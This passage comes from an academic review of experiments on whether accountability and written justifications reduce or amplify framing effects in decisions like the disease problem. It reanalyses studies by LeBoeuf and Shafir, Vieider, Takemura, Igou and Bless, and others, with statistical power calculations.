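If written reasons work by making people think harder, they should most help people who would otherwise rely on shortcuts. Kim, Goldstein and colleagues (2005), in *Framing effects in younger and older adults*, found some support for this. Older adults were more susceptible to framing than younger ones when they were not asked for reasons, but the two groups did not differ when the experimenters asked for a justification. Kim and colleagues conclude that older people may rely more on shortcuts by default but will think more systematically when prompted.

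Their result is about the gap between the age groups, which could close even if both groups still showed a framing effect. *Eliminating Risk Biases in Elderly Decision-Making*, a Tufts University thesis, describes a similar pattern with a different prompt. Instructions to use critical reasoning reduced the framing effect in older adults but did not change it in younger adults.

Woodhead found almost the opposite. Her older adults who listed pros and cons still showed a framing effect, both with the figures by date and with the figures by interval. The older control group showed the effect only with the figures by interval, where F was 43 points. With the figures by date, almost the same share of that group chose surgery under either wording (53.3% and 53.8%), so if listing had any effect there, it increased the framing effect. Woodhead also reports that older adults who had given or received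 care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less likely to show the effect, so knowing about an illness may reduce framing effects more than filling in a questionnaire does.

Kim and colleagues asked for a justification, while Woodhead asked for a list about a disease that many of her older participants had seen up close. That difference could explain part of the conflict, but Woodhead had only about 15 older people per group, so her results could also be noise. Researchers also disagree about whether older people are more susceptible to framing. *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging* (2018) reports no significant effect of age on an overall framing score in a gambling task (p = .13), though older people were more easily swayed when the stakes were highest. If the age gap appears in some tasks and not others, a study in which giving reasons seems to close it is weak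 evidence about the effect of giving reasons.

### LeBoeuf and Shafir's seven problems

LeBoeuf and Shafir thought researchers had accepted the benefit of written reasons on thin evidence. Most experiments had used only one or two problems. Two experiments that asked every participant for a justification had still found framing effects, but they had no control group to show whether the effects were smaller than usual. The pair gave 365 Princeton undergraduates a selection from seven problems that earlier researchers had used. Each student saw one version of each problem. Half of the students only marked the option they preferred, and the other half also had to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice" on every problem.

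The number of problems varied between questionnaires, so the number of respondents did too. The table combines results from students who gave reasons and those who didn't.

| Problem | Students | Responses under the two descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 234 | Chose the gamble: 28% (saved), 68% (die) |
| $400 for certain, or an equal chance of $300 or $500 | 333 | Chose the gamble: 28% (as gains), 57% (as losses) |
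| Whether to buy a $20 theatre ticket after a loss | 230 | Would buy: 83% (had lost $20), 63% (had lost a ticket) |
| Election between Frank and Carl | 363 | Voted for Carl: 57% (Carl stands for the status quo), 39% (Frank does) |
| Surgery or radiation for cancer | 331 | Chose radiation: 27% (survival), 51% (mortality) |
| A cut in real wages | 360 | Fairness out of 4: 2.79 (pay rises in money terms), 2.35 (pay falls) |
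| Child allowances for poor and rich families | 173 | Support for giving the poor more, from −1 to 1: 0.45 (as a benefit), −0.90 (as a surcharge) |

The description made a significant difference in every problem (all p < .001). LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the two versions of the theatre and election problems differ in slightly more than wording, since losing a ticket is not quite the same event as losing a banknote. They also scored each student on how often their answers went in the direction expected from the frame. A score of 0.50 would mean the frame had no influence. The average was 0.63, which corresponds to an average F of about 26 points.

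The researchers then looked for interactions, which are signs that one factor changes the effect of another. They had also measured each student's need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys hard thinking. The three factors were frame, reasons and need for cognition, which gave four possible interactions for each problem and 28 in all. Only one was significant. But only seven of the 28 directly test whether written reasons change the framing effect, and another seven don't involve the frame at all, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests.

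The significant interaction was one of those seven, and it showed a larger framing effect when students gave reasons. In the choice between surgery and radiation, students who gave no reasons showed no significant framing effect (p = .29), while those who gave reasons showed a strong one (p < .0007). F was probably around 10 points without reasons and around 30 with them, judging from the test statistics and assuming equal groups. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly give this result little weight, because at least one of seven independent tests would come out significant about 30% of the time even if reasons never mattered.

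However, Almashat and colleagues found the opposite for this type of choice. The students in both experiments had to write about the treatments. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students only had to support the treatment they preferred, and they could easily use the mortality figures to argue for radiation. Almashat's students had to write about both treatments before choosing. This may be why the results differ, though one is a single significant result out of seven and the other comes from a small sample. Igou and Bless (2007), in *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, theorize that effortful thinking itself can strengthen framing.

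The evidence on need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, is firmer. Smith and Levin (1996) had found a framing effect only among people with low scores. Among 365 students, however, LeBoeuf and Shafir found a correlation of 0.02 between need for cognition and their framing score, and the true correlation probably lies between −0.08 and 0.12. A single description swayed students who enjoyed thinking as easily as it swayed the others. A difference appeared only in a separate study, in which LeBoeuf and Shafir showed people both versions. Discussing a problem may not reduce framing effects either. Milch (2008) had existing groups discuss framing problems before deciding, and found a similar effect for groups and individuals in a risky choice.

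### How large a reduction they could have missed

LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that more thought does not protect people from framing effects when they see only one description. They found no reduction in the effect, but this is evidence only against reductions large enough for their experiment to detect. For the disease problem, the experiment could have detected only very large reductions.

Suppose that written reasons cut the framing effect in half, from 40 points to 20. The gamble would then attract 28% in the gain frame and 68% in the loss frame without reasons, and 38% and 58% with them. If each of the four groups has n people, the variance of each share is p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up to 0.898/n. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true moderation must be 2.80 standard errors from zero. This gives

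n = 2.80² × 0.898 / 0.20² ≈ 176 people per group,

or some 700 in all. LeBoeuf and Shafir had 234 students on this problem, about 58 per group, so they had only a 36% chance of detecting a reduction by half. If reasons had removed the effect altogether, they would have had a chance of about 89%. Their result is therefore good evidence against the claim that a written rationale eliminates the effect in the disease problem. It says little about the halving that Lee and Lee's figures for human lives suggest.

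The child allowance problem is much more informative, although fewer students answered it. Its wording had such a large effect that LeBoeuf and Shafir would have had a 98% chance of detecting a drop by half when students wrote reasons. They found no significant change. But this problem asks about fairness and involves no gamble, so students may have approached it differently from a choice between a sure rescue and a risky one.

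If giving reasons had halved the framing effect in all six of the other problems, each test would have had a 14% to 38% chance of being significant, and the chance of at least one significant reduction would have been about 80%, treating the tests as independent. No test showed a significant reduction, so a general halving is unlikely but still possible. The results are also quite compatible with reasons helping on some problems and not others. LeBoeuf and Shafir could have run a stronger test by comparing the overall framing scores of students who gave reasons and students who didn't, which would have used all 365 students at once. They reported that analysis only for need for cognition.

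A new experiment would need even more people, because their 40-point effect in the disease problem was unusually large. If F without reasons is closer to DeKay's 23.7 points, detecting a reduction by half would take about 490 people per group, or nearly 2,000 in all, to test one instruction. Testing whether it matters that people write before choosing, or that they list the drawbacks of the option they prefer, would take about another thousand people for each added version of the form.

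## Accountability when people see both descriptions

Someone who reads only that 200 people will be saved and chooses the sure option won't find a mistake by rereading the description, because her choice is reasonable. If she then reads that 400 people will die and prefers the gamble, she has given two different answers to the same question. She may notice this herself, and an interviewer who sees both answers probably will.

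The second description therefore gives an accountable person something to correct. It also meets Simonson and Nye's condition, because she can expect an interviewer to think that choosing the same programme twice is more rational than choosing each once. She can choose consistently without working out which description, if either, to trust.

### Vieider's experiment

Vieider (2008), an economist mainly interested in financial incentives, ran the most direct test in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*. In experiments on incentives, people who play for real stakes often do so in front of the experimenter, while people who make hypothetical choices stay anonymous. Vieider pointed out that any difference between the two groups might come from having to answer to someone, so he varied incentives and accountability separately.

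He recruited 166 volunteers at Erasmus University Rotterdam, with an average age of about 22, and paid each €15. Roughly half believed that nobody could trace their answers, and dropped their questionnaires in a cardboard box on the way out. The others knew in advance that they would carry theirs to another room, where an experimenter would interview them about their choices. Within each half, some people made hypothetical choices and others had a one-in-five chance of playing one of their choices for real money. Winners collected their money in sealed envelopes from a secretary on a different floor, so playing for money did not take away their anonymity.

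Vieider printed both versions of one problem on the same page to encourage comparison, and everyone answered both. In the gain frame, people received €20 and chose between another €5 for certain and a 25% chance of another €20. In the loss frame, they received €40 and chose between losing €15 for certain and a 75% chance of losing €20. In both frames, the sure option leaves them with €25, and the gamble gives them a 25% chance of ending with €40 and a 75% chance of ending with €20, which also averages €25. A common complaint about the disease problem is that people can read its numbers as "at least" that many. Nobody can read these amounts that way, but people have to combine the initial gift with the later gain or loss to see that the versions match.

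Vieider counted the people who reversed their preference, choosing the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other. The last column gives the framing effect F, calculated from his counts.

| Stakes and audience | People | Sure for gains, gamble for losses | Gamble for gains, sure for losses | All reversals | F, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, no interview | 43 | 18 | 6 | 56% | 28 |
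| Hypothetical, interview | 43 | 14 | 3 | 40% | 26 |
| Real, no interview | 42 | 15 | 7 | 52% | 19 |
| Real, interview | 38 | 6 | 8 | 37% | −5 |

Reversals were about 16 points less common among people who expected an interview, whether the stakes were hypothetical or real. The difference is significant when the two kinds of stakes are combined (p = .041), but only marginal for each separately (p = .066 and .083, on more lenient one-sided tests). Playing for real money had no detectable effect on the number of reversals (p = .73).

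The accountable participants had clearly noticed the announcement. They were more likely to say that they expected to justify their decisions, and they spent almost seven minutes longer on the questionnaire, which also included other tasks. These figures come from the working paper. The abstract of the version in *Experimental Economics*, Vieider (2011), *Separating real incentives and accountability*, gives no counts but also reports that accountability reduced reversals and money did not.

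### Fewer reversals or a weaker frame?

People can reverse their choice for reasons other than the frame. Both options are worth €25 on average, so many participants may have had no firm preference between them. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would reverse half the time, and people who expected no interview reversed only slightly more often, 54% of the time. The direction of their reversals shows the frame's effect. When the wording changed from gains to losses, 33 of them switched from the sure option to the gamble, and only 13 switched from the gamble to the sure option.

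Since F is the share of people who switch in the expected direction minus the share who switch the opposite way, Vieider's counts give:

- without an interview, (33 − 13) / 85 = 20/85, or 24 points
- with an interview, (20 − 11) / 81 = 9/81, or 11 points

The moderation is −12 points. To see how reliable it is, score each person 1 for an expected reversal, −1 for an opposite one and 0 for consistency. The variance of the scores in a group is the share of people who reversed minus F², which gives a standard error of

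√[(0.541 − 0.055)/85 + (0.383 − 0.012)/81] ≈ 0.10.

The moderation is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −32 to +8 points. Vieider's p = .041 is therefore reasonable evidence that accountable people contradicted themselves less often, but much weaker evidence that the wording had less influence on which option they chose.

There is some sign in the counts that framing had less influence on people who were accountable. Over the whole experiment, expected reversals fell from 39% without an interview to 25% with one, while opposite reversals hardly changed, at 15% and 14%. If accountability had only made people less careless, both kinds should have become rarer. Vieider writes that accountability reduced both, but this is true only with hypothetical stakes. With real stakes, opposite reversals rose slightly, from 7 of 42 people to 8 of 38.

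The framing effect, measured by F, was 27 points with hypothetical stakes and 7 or 8 with real ones, a drop of 1.9 standard errors. This drop is larger than the one Vieider produced by announcing an interview, and the evidence for it is slightly stronger. Counting reversals hides it, because under real stakes expected reversals became rarer and opposite reversals became more common. People playing for money took far fewer gambles in the loss frame (p = .0003). An experimenter who counted reversals would therefore conclude that accountability helps and money doesn't, even though F, calculated from the same answers, gives at least as much reason to credit money.

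Vieider also analysed each frame separately, as though different people had answered each version. Accountability then had no significant overall effect on the share of gambles in either the gain frame (p = .54) or the loss frame (p = .23). His test statistics suggest that the share rose by about 5 percentage points for gains and fell by about 9 for losses. These small shifts bring the two frames closer together, as a weaker framing effect would, but each could easily be due to chance.

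If people reverse as often as Vieider's participants did, a larger experiment of the same kind would need about 930 people, split evenly between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in F from 24 points to 12. A comparable one-frame experiment would need nearly 2,000.

Of the accountable participants, 38% still reversed their choice, even though they saw both versions on one page and expected an interview. Another task in the questionnaire suggests why expecting an interview did not help more. Vieider offered people six pairs of bets on drawing red chips from a bag. In one pair, they could win €20 by drawing a single red chip from a bag with equal numbers of red and green, or by drawing seven reds in a row from a bag with 18 red and 2 green, replacing the chip each time. The first bet wins 50% of the time and the second 0.9⁷, or 48%. The single draw had the better odds in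 every pair. Seventeen of the 81 accountable participants chose it all six times, compared with two of the other 85, and accountability clearly improved choices overall (p = .0006).

Careful arithmetic helps people choose a better bet in that task, but in the framing problem it only shows them that the two questions are the same. Someone who is indifferent between €25 for certain and the gamble can choose the €25 in one question and the gamble in the other without making a mistake.

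### Takemura's 54% and 81%

Vieider compares his result with an experiment that Kazuhisa Takemura published in 1993, in which some people had to justify their choices. Vieider twice calls it a two-frame experiment, but LeBoeuf and Shafir's account of it can't confirm this. They report only the shares of people who chose the risky option when they gave a justification, which were 54% in the gain frame and 81% in the loss frame. Either design could produce these figures, and they don't report how many individuals reversed their choices, which would settle the question. Vieider's label is probably right, since he distinguishes this experiment from Takemura's 1994 one, which he correctly describes as one-frame, but he is the only source for it.

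Researchers also disagree about what the two percentages mean. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, Takemura did not regard the difference between them as a framing effect, because most people preferred the gamble under both descriptions. This fits Takemura's description of the effect in his study of decision time, where most people chose the sure option for gains and most chose the gamble for losses. LeBoeuf and Shafir reply that a frame's influence is the change in the percentages, whether or not it crosses 50%.

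They are right if the question is how far choices depend on wording. The gap between 54% and 81% gives an F of 27 points, slightly more than DeKay found with the classic disease wording. DeKay's result would also fail Takemura's test, since the sure option kept its majority in both frames. A rule based on majorities confuses how strongly the wording affects people with how much they like gambling. The rule makes sense for a committee that decides by majority vote, where a shift from 54% to 81% would not change the outcome. For one official who approves plans alone, a 27-point difference in the chance of approval is large.

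*The Framing Effect of Decision Making*, a chapter in a later book by Takemura, lists the 1993 experiment among his demonstrations that justifying a decision beforehand can control the framing effect, but LeBoeuf and Shafir list it as a case where the effect survived. Without the corresponding percentages for people who gave no justification, we can't tell how much, if at all, justification changed the effect.

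The chapter gives much fuller figures for the 1994 experiment. Takemura randomly assigned 180 students to four groups of 45, and each student saw one version of the disease problem. Among those who simply chose, 20% took the gamble in the gain frame and 69% in the loss frame. Among those who first wrote down their reasons, 53% took it in the gain frame and 38% in the loss frame. (The chapter's table swaps the headings for these two conditions, but its text is clear.) F was 49 points without written reasons and −16 with them, a moderation of −64 points, with a margin of about 27 points either way.

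This result is far stronger than any other for written reasons with a single frame, and chance can't plausibly explain all of it. It supports the idea that reasons help more when people write them before choosing. But it fits badly with the previous year's experiment. Among people who justified their choice, slightly more than half gambled in the gain frame in both experiments, but in the loss frame 81% gambled in one and 38% in the other. Something other than the demand for reasons must have differed between the experiments, possibly the problem, the instructions or the design.

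### Consistent answers from people who were framed

An official can give the same answer to both descriptions and still be influenced by the frame. Suppose she reads the gain frame first and chooses the sure option because the word "saved" appeals to her. She then recognises the loss frame as the same problem and chooses the sure option again. If she had read the loss frame first, she would have chosen the gamble both times. Another official also chooses the sure option twice, but she does so because she has worked out the full consequences and prefers a certain result, so her choice doesn't depend on the frame.

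LeBoeuf and Shafir separated these possibilities by looking at which frame people saw first. In their second study, 292 Princeton undergraduates answered both versions of the disease problem and of the election problem, with unrelated tasks in between. About half saw each frame first. LeBoeuf and Shafir changed the names of the programmes and candidates the second time to make the repetition less obvious. They again measured each student's need for cognition but did not vary accountability.

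| | Disease problem | Election problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the two versions | about 50 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| F among first answers | 57 − 25 = 32 points | 63 − 47 = 16 points |
| Gave the same answer twice | 72% | 62% |
| Switched in the expected direction | 21% | 22% |
| Switched the opposite way | 7% | 16% |
| F across both answers | 14 points | 5 points |
| Consistent, high need for cognition | 79% | 68% |
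| Consistent, low need for cognition | 65% | 56% |

Students who enjoyed thinking were more consistent on each problem (p < .009 and p < .04), and 52% of them were consistent on both, compared with 33% of the others. But the frame swayed their first answers as much as the others'. They seem to be better at noticing that they have answered the question before, rather than at resisting framing, and we can't distinguish the two from counts of reversals alone. LeBoeuf and Shafir make the same objection to Stanovich and West (1998), who linked higher cognitive ability to weaker framing effects but measured consistency across two frames.

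The table also shows how much a second description can shrink the measured effect without changing anyone's first reaction. On the disease problem, F was 32 points among first answers but 14 points across both answers. Because about half the students saw each frame first, 14 is the average of F among first answers and F among second answers, so F among second answers must have been about −4. When answering the second time, students who had just read about deaths were no more likely to gamble than students who had just read about lives saved.

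The wording still influenced some students after they had seen both versions. Some switched because the new wording appealed to them, and others repeated an answer that the old wording had led them to give. These two influences push the percentages in opposite directions and may have cancelled out. If every student had repeated the first answer, nobody would have reversed and F across both answers would have been zero, even though 25% of those who started with the gain frame would have chosen the gamble, compared with 57% of those who started with the loss frame.

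Vieider's accountable participants could have become more consistent in the same way. He printed both versions on one page, so participants could read the second before answering the first, and he reports no comparison by the order in which they read or answered them. An experimenter could test this by putting the versions on separate pages, collecting the first answer before showing the second, and telling half the participants about the interview at the start. If accountability reduced reversals but left F among first answers unchanged, it would have made people more consistent without making them less susceptible to the frame. This matters for robust approval because when an approver repeats her first answer, her answers look robust even if the first wording decided that answer.

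People who know both descriptions don't always settle on one view. LeBoeuf and Shafir, drawing on Tversky and Kahneman, compare them to someone looking at a drawing of a cube that seems to point first one way and then the other. An accountable person whose view keeps switching like this can still choose consistently by deciding which of her two reactions to report.

There is some evidence that having to give reasons can reduce framing effects among thoughtful people. Takemura's chapter describes an experiment by Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004) in which justifying a decision removed the framing effect among people with a high need for cognition but not among those with a low one. There is a hint of the same pattern in the election problem from LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study, where each student saw one frame. Giving reasons seemed to weaken the effect among students who enjoyed thinking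 and to strengthen it among the rest (p < .06). This was only one of seven problems and the result was not quite significant, so it adds little to the 2004 finding, but averaging over all students could still hide an effect of giving reasons.

### A week between the two versions

People can correct an inconsistency between their answers only if they recognise the second question as a version of the first. In *A New Look at Framing Effects*, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) gave 102 participants both frames in two sessions a week apart. The experiment covered risky-choice framing, attribute framing and goal framing, which describes either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that need for cognition was unrelated to framing effects in this experiment. They suggest that after a week even thoughtful people may not notice that the two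 versions call for the same answer.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing two experiments. Levin and colleagues did not test a shorter gap between the two frames, and they had about a third as many participants as LeBoeuf and Shafir. If thoughtful people had kept their full 14-point advantage in consistency on the disease problem, a count of reversals among 102 people would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Levin and colleagues instead compared each person's scores under the two frames, which is probably more sensitive than counting reversals, so their chance of detecting the advantage may have been higher.

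Vieider's result is also limited as a guide to ordinary work, where people may see the two descriptions weeks apart. His participants had both in front of them and an interviewer waiting in another room. An official who reads about lives saved in a briefing paper in March and about deaths in a budget request in April must remember the first document to notice any conflict. If she doesn't, she is in much the same position as someone who has seen only one description.

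## How a demand for reasons can strengthen a bias

An official who has read only that one programme saves 200 people can justify choosing it by repeating that description. If her briefing paper had described the deaths instead, she could just as easily have justified the other programme by writing that she would not condemn 400 people while there was a chance of losing nobody. A demand for reasons might therefore push her further towards the programme that the wording already favoured.

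In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people facing a difficult choice often look for or construct reasons to resolve the conflict and justify the choice to themselves and others. Psychologists call this reason-based choice. Someone who finds two options about equally attractive may choose the one she can defend more easily.

An experiment that Shafir published the same year shows that such reasons can depend only loosely on an option's merits. People compared a mediocre option with one that had some very good and some very bad features. Those who had to choose an option tended to choose the mixed one, because its good features gave them a reason to. Those who had to reject an option tended to reject the mixed one too, because of its bad features. Shafir changed the question and not the descriptions, so this isn't a framing effect, but people may find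 reasons in a gain or loss frame in much the same way.

Mercier and Sperber (2011) go further in *Why do humans reason?*, arguing that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. They think this explains why reasoning so often leads to poor decisions. If they are right, the official will produce an argument when asked for reasons but won't necessarily test it. Unlike a form with a box for reasons, a committee that argues back might find the weakness she missed.

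### More thought and larger framing effects

The most direct evidence that accountability can enlarge a framing effect comes from Igou and Bless, who found the usual framing effect in three studies with scenarios like the disease problem. In one study, they used accountability to motivate people to think hard, and the effect was larger when people were accountable. In another, they varied how much time people had to decide, and the effect was larger with more time. In the third, they used decision time as a sign of how much people had thought, and longer times went with larger effects.

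Igou and Bless's explanation is that the disease problem leaves a lot out. It doesn't mention who the 600 people are, how far to trust the estimates or what happens to anyone the description omits. People who think hard have to supply some of this themselves, and they may imagine survivors and their families if they start from the word "saved", or funerals if they start from "die". Igou and Bless call this constructive effort substantive processing. In an earlier working paper, *More thought* (2004), they reported that extra thought enlarged framing effects when people had to add information to the scenario, but not when the context reduced the need to do so.

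In Tetlock's theory of pre-emptive self-criticism, people also fill gaps, but the theory suggests the opposite result. An accountable reader told that 200 people will be saved may add that 400 will die, which brings her closer to the other description, or she may add details about the survivors, which makes her own description more vivid. Accountability could encourage either, so its effect depends on what people add as well as how hard they think.

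The study that used decision time as an indicator is the weakest of the three, because people who care more about the problem may both take longer and react more strongly to its wording. The other two avoid this difficulty by manipulating motivation and time. But only one of them involved accountability, and a single experiment is weak evidence that a framing effect differs in size between two conditions.

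Other experiments on decision time have had conflicting results. Svenson and Benson (1993) found smaller framing effects when people had only 40 seconds to choose, which fits Igou and Bless's account. But Takemura's slower participants did not show the usual reversal, Lee and Lee found large effects among hurried ones, and Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) titled their paper *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*. Hurried people have less time to work out the missing half of a description, but also less time to elaborate on the half they have read, and which matters more could depend on the problem.

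An experimenter could test Igou and Bless's explanation with DeKay's complete descriptions, which state both how many people live and how many die. If accountability increases F with the classic wording but not with the complete wording, the gaps in the classic description probably cause the increase. If accountability increases F with both wordings, people must be drawing on something else, such as the emotional tone of the words.

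### The arguments people list under each frame

Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) examined the reasons themselves in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*. They worked from query theory, according to which people search their memory first for arguments favouring one option, then for arguments favouring the other. The first search interferes with the second, so people find more support for the option they consider first.

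In the first study, 170 online participants read a version of the disease problem with 720 people at risk. They listed their thoughts, chose a programme and then sorted the thoughts by which programme each one favoured. In the gain frame, people listed on average 1.18 more thoughts favouring the sure option than favouring the gamble. In the loss frame, the difference was only 0.41. One participant's reason was "go with plan b because there is a possibility of nobody dying", which closely follows the loss frame's description of the gamble. In the gain frame, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss frame.

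People might have decided first and then listed thoughts to match, so in another study Wall and colleagues told 534 people to write arguments for both options, in an assigned order, before choosing. Calculated from the published percentages and regression coefficients, F was about 41 points when people began with the option their frame favoured and about 17 points when they began with the other. A further 576 people did the same with a more emotional version about children with Ebola, illustrated with a photograph of a recovering child or of a child's coffin. F was about 38 points when they began with the favoured option and 15 when they began with the other.

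Every participant in these two experiments wrote in support of both options, yet F remained clearly above zero whichever option they wrote about first. This suggests that listing pros and cons can't be relied on to remove the framing effect. The order in which people write seems to matter a good deal. When Wall and colleagues let people list thoughts in any order, F was 16 points with the plain version and 30 with the emotional one, so beginning with the favoured option may have enlarged the effect. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, and the 16 points came from a fairly small sample.

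Wall and colleagues did not vary accountability, but their results suggest how requiring a justification could do harm. An official who must explain why she supports a programme will naturally begin with the arguments for it. If she first has to write the case for the programme she is inclined to reject, the wording may influence her less, but it would still influence her, since a framing effect of 15 to 17 points remained in the study.

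### Doctors with one treatment too many

Accountability has also strengthened some biases that are not framing effects, since they arise when something other than the wording changes. Several of them seem to depend on people's search for a reason they can defend.

In *The effects of accountability on bias in physician decision making*, Schwartz, Chapman and colleagues (2004) asked members of the Iowa Academy of Family Physicians to make hypothetical treatment decisions. Some physicians could refer the patient and prescribe a common medication, or refer the patient without prescribing anything. Others also had a third option, another attractive medication. Half of the physicians had to write a defence of their decision and agree to discuss it later.

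Physicians chose referral alone more often when a second medication was available. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option should never make an existing option more popular. The violation was significantly larger among physicians who had to defend their decision.

Reason-based choice offers a simple explanation. A physician who prescribes the only medication on the list can write that it was worth trying. If the list has two, she also has to explain why she preferred one to the other, and she can avoid doing so by prescribing neither. The experiment is valuable because the participants were practising doctors rather than students. But Schwartz and colleagues combined a written defence with the prospect of a discussion, so we can't tell whether the writing or the audience made the bias worse.

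### Decoys, accountability and regret

The decoy effect is another violation of regularity. Suppose managers must choose between two candidates, one with a better interview and the other with a better work sample. They then consider a third candidate, the decoy, who interviewed as well as the first but has a worse work sample. Hardly any of them pick the decoy, but more now choose the first candidate. They can justify this by pointing out that she is better than the decoy, although that has no bearing on whether she is better than the second candidate.

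*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) describes two earlier experiments in which accountability strengthened the decoy effect. Simonson (1989) found a larger effect among people who had to justify their choice, and Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found an effect only among people who expected to justify theirs. Connolly and colleagues suspected that people accept a weaker argument when they have to satisfy someone else than when they have to satisfy themselves.

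To test this, researchers asked 242 business students to choose among three jobs or three candidates for plant manager. Each set had two main options and a decoy, which resembled one main option for some students and the other for the rest. Before choosing, one group learned that they would write an essay explaining their decision process, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that researchers would interview some of them. A second group read a reminder that they might later be dissatisfied, regret the decision and wish they had picked another option. A control group read neither message.

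The table combines both tasks and shows the share of people who chose the more popular of the two main options. The last column is that share when the decoy favoured this option minus the share when the decoy favoured its rival. This difference measures sensitivity to the decoy, just as F measures sensitivity to the wording.

| Group | Decoy favoured it | Decoy favoured its rival | Decoy effect, in points |
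|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 87.5% | 50.0% | 37.5 |
| Accountable to others | 100.0% | 47.5% | 52.5 |
| Reminded of regret | 56.4% | 73.2% | −16.8 |

In these figures, calculated from the published counts, the decoy effect was 15 points higher under accountability, with a 95% margin of about 24 points either way. An increase is therefore uncertain, and Connolly and colleagues claim only that accountability did not reduce the effect. The first column also left little room for an increase, because the control group was already close to 90%. The reminder of regret lowered the decoy effect by 54 points, with a margin of 28, which is too much to attribute to chance. The remaining effect was negative but not significantly different from zero. In a smaller experiment with 62 students, 87% of the control group chose the option that the decoy favoured, compared with 62% of those who read about regret.

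Only about half of the accountable students said afterwards that they had expected to explain themselves. Of the 39 who did, 37 chose the option the decoy favoured. Expecting to give reasons seems to have strongly amplified the decoy's effect, but the students who took the warning seriously may have differed from the others to begin with.

After choosing, all the students described how they had decided. Thirty-eight percent of the accountable students noted that the decoy was plainly worse than one of the other options, compared with 15% of the control group and 14% of those reminded of regret. Across all three groups, 52 of the 53 who noted this had chosen the option that beat the decoy. The accountable students also gave good arguments more often. Sixty percent wrote that their choice was better on the feature they considered more important, compared with 38% of the control group. They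 seem to have collected more arguments of every kind without rejecting the bad one based on the decoy, although some may have thought of these arguments only after choosing.

Connolly and colleagues conclude that "I picked a winner" is a good enough reason to give others but fails when people examine it for themselves. Compared with the control group, students reminded of regret reported trying harder and being more concerned with justifying the choice to themselves. Students held accountable reported more concern with justifying it to others, but no significant increase in effort.

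The reminder that they might wish they had chosen something else may instead have simply put students off whichever option first appealed to them. If so, it would weaken a good first impression as readily as a bad one. The slightly negative decoy effect in that group fits this explanation, but it could also be chance.

The accountability instruction in this experiment also met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought. Students learned of it before choosing, nobody told them what the graduate student thought, and the essay was about their decision process. The bias still didn't decrease. Connolly and colleagues mention one possible reason they found no clear increase either. Simonson and Nowlis (2000) found that giving reasons and expecting an evaluation have opposite effects on the decoy effect, and the students expected both.

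### When people read too much into the evidence

With a decoy, people can justify their choice with a reason that requires little thought. Tetlock and Boettger's study of the dilution effect shows that accountability can also do harm by making people think harder. In their experiment, unaccountable participants who knew only how many hours a student named Robert studied predicted grades 0.58 points away from the university average of 3.0. Adding irrelevant details reduced that distance to 0.32 points. Among accountable participants, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11 points, a drop about twice as large.

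Their notes show how this happened. One student read that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months and inferred that he was emotionally unstable, and so likely to get poor grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. When the details were irrelevant, the students who formed the most complex impressions moderated their predictions most (a correlation of −0.46). Complex thinking, which had protected Tetlock's jurors from first impressions, led these students to find meaning in irrelevant details.

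An accountable reader of the disease problem could overinterpret its wording in the same way. She might decide, for example, that a writer who mentions lives saved must be confident in the rescue. The wording would then influence her more than it would influence someone who had thought less.

In a later paper, *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) reported that accountability strengthened people's tendency to leave things as they are when a change would harm someone. This makes sense if people expect more blame for harm they cause than for harm they allow to continue. Another possible cause, from query theory, is that people tend to think of arguments for the status quo first. But both programmes in the disease problem are new, so a preference for the status quo can't explain a change in F.

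Accountability does not enlarge every bias. The four researchers who ran the physician experiment also studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007, *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*). Anchors had a large influence on doctors' judgments, and accountability did not reduce it. The anchors had no detectable effect on which treatment the doctors chose. Reason-based choice predicts that accountability will amplify a bias when the source of the bias also provides an argument people would be willing to repeat in public. A doctor can hardly defend an estimate by citing an arbitrary number, so the theory gives no grounds to expect amplification here.

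### When to expect a larger framing effect

Framing meets that requirement, since "200 people will be saved" is a respectable argument. It is a better argument than the one a decoy provides, because it is relevant to the choice and its only fault is that it is incomplete. This makes regret a less promising remedy for framing than for the decoy effect. A student who re-examines "this candidate beats the decoy" has enough information to see that the argument is weak, but an official who re-examines the gain frame may find nothing wrong with it. Like the fear of blame for a bad outcome, the thought of regret could also put her off the gamble equally in both frames and leave F unchanged.

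Framing experiments give only limited support for the idea that a demand for reasons strengthens framing effects, and they show that it does not do so in general. Igou and Bless found a stronger effect under accountability. LeBoeuf and Shafir found one when people wrote down their reasons for choosing between surgery and radiation, but not in any of their other six problems. The effect shrank greatly in Takemura's 1994 experiment and in Lee and Lee's problem about animals.

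Some simple arithmetic with DeKay's figures shows why the results could vary so much. Suppose that a share *a* of accountable people work out the missing half of the description and then behave like those who read complete descriptions, for whom F was 9.9 points. Another share *b* adopt the argument in their frame and always choose accordingly, so that F among them is 100. The rest behave as people normally do with the classic wording, with an F of 23.7. The overall effect is

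F = 9.9*a* + 100*b* + 23.7(1 − *a* − *b*),

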